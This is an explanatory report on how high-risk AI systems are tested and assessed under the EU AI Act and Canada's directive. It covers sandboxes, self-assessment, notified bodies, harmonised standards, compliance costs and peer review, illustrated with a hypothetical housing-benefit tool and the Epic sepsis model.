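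Fair consent is hard to obtain from people who need help with the rent. Applicants may fear that refusing will harm their claim, so the agency would have to offer those who refuse the ordinary process with no extra delay. Asking for consent can also distort the results. If people with irregular earnings refuse more often than others, the test will underestimate the tool's miss rate.

The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's outputs. An officer can easily disregard a low score but can't undo an eviction, so in a housing pilot the agency should keep low scorers where they would have been in the old queue. It could also promise not to reclaim wrongful payments that a family has already spent.

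### The 2026 extension to regulated products

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The European Union's amendment extended it to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The testing rules in the laws on those products still apply.

Section B of Annex I covers products such as vehicles and, since the amendment, machinery. The new Article 60a lets each member state choose whether to allow live testing for these products. A state that allows it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The provider and the authority must agree on the test plan, so the authority's silence does not count as agreement.

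Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent, but omits the requirement that outputs be reversible, which would make little sense for a vehicle's emergency braking. The framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but each member state has to work out what this means for tests with irreversible effects.

### Regulatory sandboxes

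A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year after the original deadline, and may share it with other states. The Commission's AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises.

The housing company and the authority would agree on a plan, which could include a live test. The authority would advise the company on how to meet the Act's requirements and could suspend testing if it found a serious risk that could not be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to applicants.

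A sandbox can also let the company reuse personal data collected for other purposes. Article 59 allows this if the participant is developing a system in the public interest, such as one to improve public services, and other data would not be enough. The reuse must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. The company could therefore use this provision to test the tool on old housing files, but not to approve new applications.

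At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take "positively into account". The company still has to complete its conformity assessment. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so applicants may never find out what went wrong during the tests.

### How the Epic sepsis model performed elsewhere

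A sepsis prediction model used in American hospitals shows how far a developer's results can differ from performance at a new site. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, developed the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

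*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis (67%). It still produced alerts for 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis.

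Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold could have reduced missed cases, but with more false alarms. It couldn't have raised the figure of 0.63, which covers all possible thresholds, although retraining on local data might have. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap.

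A European housing agency could have the same problem with a tool that had passed the provider's tests. The AI Act requires the provider to state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it, but doesn't make every deployer repeat the accuracy test before first use. A Canadian department remains responsible for testing a system it buys. An agency in either place could run the tool on its own applications, without using the results in decisions, before relying on the provider's figures.

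### When the underlying language model changes

A system can also change after it has passed its tests. Suppose the housing tool uses a language model on a supplier's servers to read payslips and passes the earnings to its own scoring model. If the supplier installs a new version that reports weekly pay as monthly pay, the tool may calculate the wrong income for thousands of applicants, even though the housing company has changed nothing.

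Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this kind of change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. Much of the drop was due to formatting marks that the June version added around its code, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had become worse at programming. But a program that required plain code would still have failed.

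These versions are long out of date, but the problem affects any product built on a model that somebody else can replace. The housing company could ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, and run the same few hundred payslips through the model every week to detect changes. The supplier may eventually retire the fixed version, so the company also needs time to test the replacement.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of this requirement can lead to fines. The article doesn't expressly mention notice of new versions, but the housing company could reasonably demand it.

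### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has had a conformity assessment needs a new one after a *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The rule applies even if the current deployer continues to use the modified system.

| Change to the housing tool | Likely result |
|---|---|
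| Security patch that leaves all scores unchanged | No new assessment |
| Retraining within limits documented in the first assessment | No new assessment |
| Unplanned new language model that changes error rates for some groups | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| Unplanned move of the decision threshold from 60 to 70, raising the miss rate from 4% to 10% | Tool fails its 5% limit; provider must correct it |
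| Extension to detecting benefit fraud | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

The provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it has repeated the tests. It needs to check the results for each group, because a new language model might make more errors for disabled applicants and fewer for the self-employed without changing the average. The figures for each group in the technical documentation would then be wrong, which is a good reason to treat the change as substantial.

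For systems that continue to learn after launch, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented. A statement that the company "may use later models" would hardly meet that standard, because it specifies neither the change nor its effect. A better plan would name the tests that every new version must pass, the permitted error rates and the version to restore after a failure.

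A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's obligations for the modified system. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

Canada has no equivalent to a new conformity assessment, and the directive doesn't expressly require a department to repeat the bias tests when it updates its impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposes that departments keep every released version of a system's software components, which would let testers compare old and new versions. A department could keep old versions of its own scoring model, but not of a language model that stays on the supplier's servers.

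## Self-assessment by the provider under the EU AI Act

After testing, the housing company carries out the conformity assessment itself, under internal control. Annex VI describes the procedure in a few sentences. Most of the work is preparing the documents that the company must have before it starts the assessment.

### Which systems qualify

Article 43 requires internal control for every system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover all the listed areas except biometrics. Providers in these areas cannot use a notified body instead. The housing company could hire an auditor, but the auditor's report wouldn't replace its own assessment.

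The provider of a biometric system, such as software that identifies people in a crowd, may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, the provider must go to a notified body for assessment under Annex VII. As of December 2026, the standards on accuracy, data and most other requirements are unfinished, so biometric providers can't yet use internal control in practice. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which usually also involves a notified body.

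Recital 125 explains that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while other AI systems carry different risks. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

### When a public authority builds its own tool

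A housing agency that builds its own tool is the provider even though it never sells anything, because the amended Act's definitions, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, cover public authorities and systems for one's own use. An agency that commissions the tool from a contractor and runs it under its own name is also the provider, so the agency, rather than the contractor, has to assess the tool and sign the declaration of conformity.

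One organisation then builds the tool, assesses it and uses it on applicants. Annex VI doesn't require the person who checks the tool to be independent of the development team. An agency could assign the check to its internal auditors, who at least don't report to the manager responsible for the launch. Recital 81 also lets public authorities adopt the quality management rules as part of a national or regional system, so a ministry could write one set of procedures for all its agencies.

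### The quality management system

Under Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system consists of the written policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its work. It covers the whole company, so a provider can use the same one for all its products. Article 17 lists thirteen subjects, from design control to communication with authorities.

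For the housing company, the documents would include:

- a procedure for changes, which states who may move the decision threshold and which tests must come first
- a testing schedule, with the person responsible for each test
- rules for obtaining old benefit files, restoring them to their state on arrival and deleting them afterwards
- an incident procedure, which tells staff what to do when an agency reports that an eligible family has lost its home
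- a list of responsibilities, including the name of a manager who can stop a release

The incident procedure requires some legal judgment because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but doesn't mention eviction. The company should decide before launch which evictions it would report, because an employee who faces the first case under pressure may be tempted not to report it.

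### The technical documentation

The second set of documents covers the tool itself. The provider must complete these documents before launch and keep them up to date. Annex IV has nine headings, which the housing company might fill in as follows.

| Annex IV heading | Content for the housing tool |
|---|---|
| General description | Intended purpose, version, the screens officers see, instructions for use |
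| Development | Design choices, origin and labelling of old files, any outside model, signed and dated test reports |
| Operation and limits | Miss rates overall and for particular groups; known problems, such as crumpled payslips |
| Choice of metrics | Why the company measured misses and wrongful approvals separately |
| Risk management | Eviction during a long wait, repayment demands, and the measures against each |
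| Changes over the system's life | Each retraining and its effect on the error rates |
| Standards applied | Standards the company followed, and its own solutions for everything they don't cover |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy |
| Monitoring after launch | Figures that agencies send back, and the values that trigger an investigation |

The heading on development is the most demanding because it requires the provider to explain the assumptions and trade-offs behind its design. For example, the company would have to explain why it set the decision threshold at 60 rather than 50, and how many extra people wait for an officer as a result. Someone who disagrees with the choice can then see what the company decided.

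### The provider's own check

Annex VI next requires the provider to examine the technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the requirements, which an employee could do from the documents alone. Finally, the provider must verify that the actual design and development process, and the plan for monitoring after launch, match the documentation. This requires comparing the documentation with the work itself, for instance by checking that the testers used the test files named in the report.

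The Annex sets no format or minimum sample for the check, so a company could record it as a page of ticked boxes. A more useful record would list the evidence for each requirement, the person who examined it and any problems they found. For human oversight, the company might write that it watched ten officers try to override a score, that three couldn't find the button, and that all ten succeeded after a redesign.

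Under the EU AI Act, unlike in the Canadian questionnaire, strong results in one area can't offset a failure in another. If officers can't override the tool, it doesn't comply, however accurate it is.

### Getting information from a model supplier

If the tool relies on another company's language model to read payslips, the housing company can measure how often the model misreads a wage, but it can't tell from outside whether the supplier trained the model on payslips from the relevant country, or which faults other customers have reported.

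Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The documentation must cover each model's capabilities and limitations and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

The written agreement that Article 25 requires can go into more detail, for example by listing the payslip reader's known errors. The fines introduced in 2026 give the housing company some leverage over a supplier that refuses to cooperate. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so the supplier may have good grounds to withhold its training methods, but withholding a list of known errors would be harder to justify. Whatever the supplier provides, the housing company remains responsible for the finished tool.

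An agency that turns an ordinary chatbot into a benefits tool can demand this help from the chatbot's original provider, unless the provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The agency should read the provider's terms before building the tool, or it may have to complete a full conformity assessment without the necessary documents.

### Declaration, marking, registration and records

After the check, the provider signs a machine-readable EU declaration of conformity for each high-risk system. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, lists the harmonised standards used and gives the signatory's name and function. Because the housing tool processes personal data, the provider must also state in the declaration that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration.

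The CE marking on software can be digital, as long as users can easily find it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The housing tool's marking would have no such number, so an informed buyer could tell that the provider had done the assessment itself.

The provider then registers itself and the system in the EU database. For a housing tool, the entry is public and includes the intended purpose, a basic description of the data and operating logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, so an applicant could look up the tool's declared miss rate if the provider chose that metric, but the test reports behind it stay with the provider.

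The provider must keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality management documents for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The minimum for the tool's operating logs is only six months. At an agency with a nine-month queue, the log that shows why an applicant scored badly could be deleted before an officer opens the file. The agency should therefore keep logs at least until the time to appeal its decision has passed.

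### Relief for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, may present the technical documentation in a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that companies just above this size face similar administrative burdens, so they extended some of the relief to a second category, small mid-cap enterprises, which they defined as having fewer than 750 employees and higher financial limits.

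Article 17 also allows every provider to scale its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. As adopted in 2024, Article 63 let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, comply with some elements of the system in a simplified way.

This relief does not change the requirements for accuracy, data or human oversight. That is reasonable, because a mistake by a small company's tool delays an eligible family just as long as one by a large company's tool. A small town that builds its own tool may get less help than a company of the same size, because a public authority does not normally count as an enterprise.

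### What a harmonised standard adds

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider the legal presumption of compliance only after the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, as the European Commission pointed out in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman. A provider that follows a draft may be well prepared but can't rely on the presumption.

So far, one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has reached this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it on 30 July as the first standard in support of the Act. It became applicable on 14 October through a Commission implementing decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea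 publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard can help the housing company show that it has a proper testing procedure, but not that a 4% miss rate is good enough, which Article 15 covers.

Many companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. An organisation can use such a standard to manage risks to itself, like a lawsuit or a failed project, whereas the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

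The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their latest timetable in October 2025, in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They have largely missed that target, since the standards on risk management and accuracy, among others, are still in preparation.

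Even a finished draft standard may need more work. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. A company that waits for the full set of standards before starting its documentation could run out of time before December 2027.

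### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the standards

Who writes these standards matters because they have legal effects. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group objected that large technology companies dominated the drafting committee and that the public could not see the minutes or the experts' affiliations. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups and to have consultants disclose their clients.

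The dispute was partly about how two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice applied. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission replied that these principles cover standards only once they have been cited in the Official Journal. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that it didn't hold records of the experts' employers. Seven of its officials observe the committee without taking part in the drafting.

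On the balance of interests, the Commission relied on a survey that the committee ran in spring 2025. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. The Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but a count of members doesn't show who writes the text. An independent consultant may also have industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted disclosure. The Commission acknowledges that groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses still struggle with the cost and length of standards work, despite EU grants.

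The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested that the Commission use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

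The Commission sent its detailed reply nine months before these findings, so the reply doesn't show whether it will follow the suggestions. The Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct, so her decision doesn't settle whether the standards protect people well. Access to the minutes would help outsiders judge that. For example, if the committee had considered a maximum error rate and dropped it, the minutes might show who objected and why.

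### What compliance costs

The main official cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission counted human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the organisation using the system.

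A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated a higher cost of about €29,000 per system, including human oversight, for a company that did none of the required work already. It also estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to run. That expense could exceed the value of a start-up's only product, but a company with ten high-risk products can spread it across them, and one that already has a quality management system may only need to adapt it.

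The estimates predate the Act's final text and all of the standards. In a 2026 recital, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected but gave no new figure.

Good evidence can also cost far more than an average estimate. To test its 5% limit reliably, the housing company needs roughly 2,700 eligible cases, which means reviewing about 4,500 applications. If two officers each spend 20 minutes deciding every file afresh, the work takes 3,000 hours and costs €90,000 at €30 an hour, not counting a third officer's time to settle disagreements. A provider that budgets €7,000 for compliance will probably use the old decisions as they are, including the wrongful refusals.

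### Signs of a paper-only assessment

The public can see the register entry, but not the full file. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, and an agency can make access to it a condition of purchase. The table lists things in the housing company's file that should make the authority or the agency suspicious.

| In the file | What the reader could ask for |
|---|---|
| A risk list with "bias" and "privacy" but nothing about eviction or waiting times | Notes of discussions with housing officers and applicants |
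| A 5% limit that first appears after the test report | An earlier, dated version of the test plan |
| Tests of version 3.0 and a declaration for version 3.4 | Results for version 3.4, or proof that the changes left all scores the same |
| A miss rate with no number of cases and no figures for groups | The underlying results, including those for people with irregular earnings |
| The model supplier's accuracy figures | The company's own tests on real payslips |
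| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as the main proof of compliance | Evidence for each requirement in Articles 9 to 15 |
| No failed tests and no changes to the design | Fault reports and earlier versions of the risk assessment |

Some warning signs in a provider's records have innocent explanations. A small team may have tested carefully but written everything up late, and missing results for a particular group may reflect the limits on using sensitive data. A test record with no failures is harder to explain, since almost every software project finds faults during testing. If the risk assessment never led anyone to change the tool, the provider may have written the assessment after finishing the design.

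A skilled consultant could produce a file with none of these signs. A reader with little time can learn more by tracing one important claim back to its evidence. If, according to the file, the tool misses 4% of eligible applicants, the reader can ask for the list of test cases, choose twenty that the tool approved or missed, and check the original applications. A company that did the testing should be able to produce these records within a day or two.

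## Review by outside bodies: EU notified bodies and Canadian peer reviewers

The housing company can complete its self-assessment and sell the tool throughout the EU without showing its file to any outside assessor. A Canadian department with the same tool at Level II would first have to consult an expert reviewer and publish the findings. Whether outside review is required depends on the type of system or product in the EU, and on the impact level the department calculates itself in Canada.

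### When the AI Act requires a notified body

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is a biometric system, so the company must go to a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), if the Official Journal has published a standard with a restriction, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part. A company that has applied the standards in full may still choose outside assessment.

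The provider may choose any notified body unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution. In those cases, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

For a product such as a surgical robot, the law on that type of product determines the assessment procedure. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. To use it, they must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Those standards are still unfinished.

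The option to avoid outside assessment had made it unclear whether AI in these products was high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment, and on a strict reading, a law that lets manufacturers avoid it doesn't require it. AI in many toys would then be exempt from the Act's requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argued against this reading because the Act's special rule for these manufacturers would apply to nobody. The amendment supports their view, since it treats AI in these products as high-risk and still lets manufacturers choose the procedure.

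Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, also found a gap that the amendment left open. EU law on medical devices exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment, even in high-risk classes, except for implants in the highest class. Custom-made software that guides treatment can belong to that class because a wrong answer could kill the patient, but it still needs no notified body. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and its provider doesn't have to meet the requirements on data, testing or human oversight.

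A system, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, can also fall under both routes. Under the amendment, its provider follows the procedure in the product law.

### Why most Annex III systems never reach one

Providers of high-risk systems in the other seven areas of Annex III must use internal control unless the Commission extends outside assessment to those areas under Article 43(6). It would do so through a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts itself. Parliament or the Council could block the act by objecting within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

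The Commission may impose all or part of Annex VII. For the housing tool, it could require a notified body to examine the test data and results without auditing the whole company. This would need fewer assessors and still cover the evidence that matters most to applicants, such as the miss rate for people with irregular earnings.

The Commission is unlikely to soon use its power to require notified bodies to assess AI systems for public benefits. It must first judge how well internal control has worked, which it can't do until some time after December 2027. Notified bodies also have little reason to hire experts on benefits while the Act doesn't require them to assess these systems. The official codes for notified bodies' work don't yet cover such systems either, so the Commission would have to add a code, and bodies would have to apply for it.

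### What an Annex VII assessment involves

Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets out two examinations, one of the company's quality management system and one of the technical documentation for each AI system. The stadium company's application would list every AI system that its quality management system covers. The company must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

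The notified body first decides whether the company's quality management system meets Article 17, and must give the company reasons for its decision. If the company later wants to change an approved procedure, for example by letting engineers release new versions without a manager's approval, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the quality management system still complies.

The notified body then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it has a right to full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task. The company can provide this access remotely.

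Suppose the stadium company reports that its cameras wrongly match one spectator in 10,000. In a crowd of 40,000, about four innocent people would be stopped at the gate. If the company tested only in daylight, the notified body can ask for tests at night. An error rate of one in 1,000 under floodlights would mean stopping 40 people. If the company's tests are still unsatisfactory, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

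Access to the model is much harder to obtain. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking compliance and find them insufficient. It must then make a reasoned request, and the laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. The notified body might need this access if the cameras made far more errors for one ethnic group and neither the data nor further tests explained why. A provider could delay the earlier steps but would gain little, because the notified body can't properly certify a system it has been unable to check.

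If the system complies, the notified body issues a *Union technical documentation assessment certificate*, which may include conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. A system that fails because of its training data has to be retrained before the provider can apply again, so the stadium company couldn't make up for a lack of night-time images by describing it in the instructions.

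After certification, the company must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The housing company uses internal control, so it makes the equivalent decision itself.

The notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems and run more tests on certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval between audits, but under Article 44 a certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before renewal. If the notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time.

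### Independence and competence

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, but they may use an assessed system that the body needs for its own operations.

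The ban on conflicting activities applies in particular to consultancy, so a notified body can't advise the stadium company on how to pass and then assess the result. It must also have permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. It may use outside experts, but it needs enough knowledge of its own to judge their work.

Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. They must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities that supervise them, unless the law requires disclosure.

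Article 31 prevents a notified body from owning a share in the result, but the provider still usually chooses and pays it, so a body that often refuses certificates may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have this kind of contract with providers.

### Checking both the product and the company

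Before the 2026 amendment, the assessment of AI in a regulated product could leave out the manufacturer's quality management system. Some product laws let an assessor examine a sample design and then rely on the manufacturer to make later units match it. This works better for a pressure valve than for AI that changes with new data, because a single inspection can't show how the manufacturer will respond when the AI's performance declines.

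Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in all the relevant product laws and found that many differ fundamentally from Annex VII. They considered it essential for AI to assess the organisation behind the system and to continue surveillance while the system is in use. The Commission had proposed adding the quality-system assessment, but its proposal would also have removed the clauses on examining and testing the AI system, so some manufacturers could have had their quality system assessed without anyone testing the product.

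Under the final amendment, notified bodies for these products must assess and monitor the quality management system, and they keep the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. A system with unsuitable training data must still be retrained. These requirements correct the main weakness that Jacobs and colleagues identified in the proposal.

### Designation and the 2026 codes

An organisation becomes a notified body when a national notifying authority designates it and informs the Commission and the other member states. It usually first obtains *accreditation*, the national accreditation body's confirmation that it is competent for a particular kind of assessment. For Annex VII work, the European network of accreditation bodies recommends the standard for organisations that certify products. A standard only for auditors of management systems would be too narrow, because Annex VII also requires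 an assessment of the technical documentation.

The 2026 amendment is meant to speed up designation for organisations that already assess products. An organisation can apply once and be assessed once for both the AI Act and a product law, if that product law provides for such a procedure. An organisation that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

The amendment also added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess.

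| Type of code | What it covers | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | AI in regulated products, with one code for each product law | 11 |
| AIB | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | 3 |
| AIH | The technology, such as image processing, generative AI or agentic AI | 8 |

The stadium company would need a notified body that holds the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. An organisation competent only in speech would not qualify. The technology codes are broad, however. A single code covers all generative AI, so it doesn't distinguish experience with a chatbot from experience with a system that writes medical reports.

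### The January 2028 deadline

Notified bodies under the product laws can assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. Their existing designation must have included checks that they meet the relevant requirements of Article 31 on independence, integrity and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

BSI (2026), a certification group with an interest in the outcome, pointed out that authorities had checked whether medical-device assessors understood medical devices, but had no reason to check whether they understood risks specific to AI, because the AI Act didn't exist yet. The assessors' independence is easier to establish, since the product laws have similar rules. If authorities apply the competence condition strictly, few existing bodies may benefit from the temporary arrangement.

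The deadline is also unclear. According to a recital, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a date by which the bodies must apply. A notified body that applied on time but had no answer by February 2028 couldn't be sure it was allowed to continue. The requirements for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so an interruption would fall in the six months before then, when manufacturers most need assessments.

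### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The amendment added a different arrangement for some systems in Article 75(1e). If the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs outside assessment, the Office is also responsible for that assessment. Examples would be an emotion-recognition system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or a biometric system on a very large online platform.

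The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does it badly.

This arrangement appears to let the Commission choose the assessor, although the article doesn't describe how. A notified body would then have less reason to please the provider, because its next assignment would come from the Commission. If the arrangement works, it would be worth extending to other biometric systems, since the provider could still pay for the assessment.

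### How many notified bodies there are

There may still be no notified bodies designated under the AI Act. Before the amendment was adopted, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt the necessary implementing rules. The amendment has since supplied one missing piece, the list of codes.

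The Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA, a testing and certification company, for biometric AI systems under the Act. DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation to receive this accreditation. At least one organisation has therefore prepared for the work, but accreditation alone doesn't make DEKRA a notified body.

There are more candidates for medical devices. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper by the German medical-technology association, counted 51 notified bodies under the EU's medical-device regulation. Almost all were already authorised to assess medical software. It is less clear how many have enough AI specialists, and Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of assessors could hinder the AI Act.

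These organisations have commercial interests. Manufacturers generally prefer later deadlines, and notified bodies want an easier route to designation. BVMed asked for at least 24 more months, while the legislators postponed the product rules by 12. Team-NB's concern about the sequence is still reasonable, because a manufacturer can't complete an assessment until a notified body is authorised to carry it out. Under Team-NB's timetable, the authorities and manufacturers would have less than two years for both steps.

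Providers of biometric systems have even less time. Their duties start on 2 December 2027, and the temporary power of product assessors doesn't cover them. If designation begins in early 2027, the stadium company will have less than a year to find a notified body and pass the assessment. It could instead sell its first system before December and rely on the grace period for unchanged designs. A shortage of assessors could therefore encourage companies to launch biometric systems without an outside assessment.

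### Who can be a peer reviewer in Canada

The Canadian process relies on individual experts and does not require designated organisations. Systems at Levels II, III and IV must have a peer review before launch. The Government of Canada's guide requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. At Level IV, at least two experts must produce at least two independent reports.

The guide strongly recommends several reviewers at every level, because one person may not understand both the technology and its ethical effects. For the housing tool, a statistician could check the miss rates while a public policy specialist examined the waiting times and the appeal process. The guide also recommends consulting affected groups where possible, so the department could ask a tenants' association about the risk of eviction.

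A reviewer needs at least five years of relevant work experience, though the department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. The reviewer must have, or be able to get, the necessary security clearance. The department may choose experts from federal, provincial or municipal governments, academics, civil society researchers or vendors. It may also use a data and automation advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat.

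The directive's 2023 text let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, an option the guide doesn't mention. If access to the article was restricted, the department also had to publish an open summary in plain language. For a tool that decides people's benefits, a journal article is a poor substitute for a review of the actual service. Journal referees might find an error in the method, but they wouldn't normally check whether the department had scored its impact assessment correctly or prepared its officers.

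### Commissioning the review

The department chooses the reviewer and signs an agreement that sets out the scope, deadlines and expected report. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The review should come late enough for the reviewer to see the system that will go live, but early enough for the department to correct faults. Privacy assessments should come first, and the impact and security assessments should be complete or under way.

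Before signing, the reviewer must disclose any conflict of interest. The guide's examples include earlier work on the system, a professional relationship and payment for the review. Payment is allowed if the department deals with the conflict. The payment should be fair and documented, and should go to the reviewer's institution where possible.

The guide also advises departments to choose a reviewer from outside their organisation and to be careful about reviewing each other's systems, since both might be inclined to be generous. A department must end its agreement with the reviewer if it can't resolve a conflict of interest. But the department itself judges whether the conflict is serious, which is a weaker safeguard than the EU's requirement that an authority assess a notified body's independence.

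### What the reviewer sees and checks

The suggested file includes the system's purpose, source code, architecture, performance results, bias tests, audit trails and a summary of what the department heard in consultations. The department should also point out weaknesses it knows about, such as incomplete training data.

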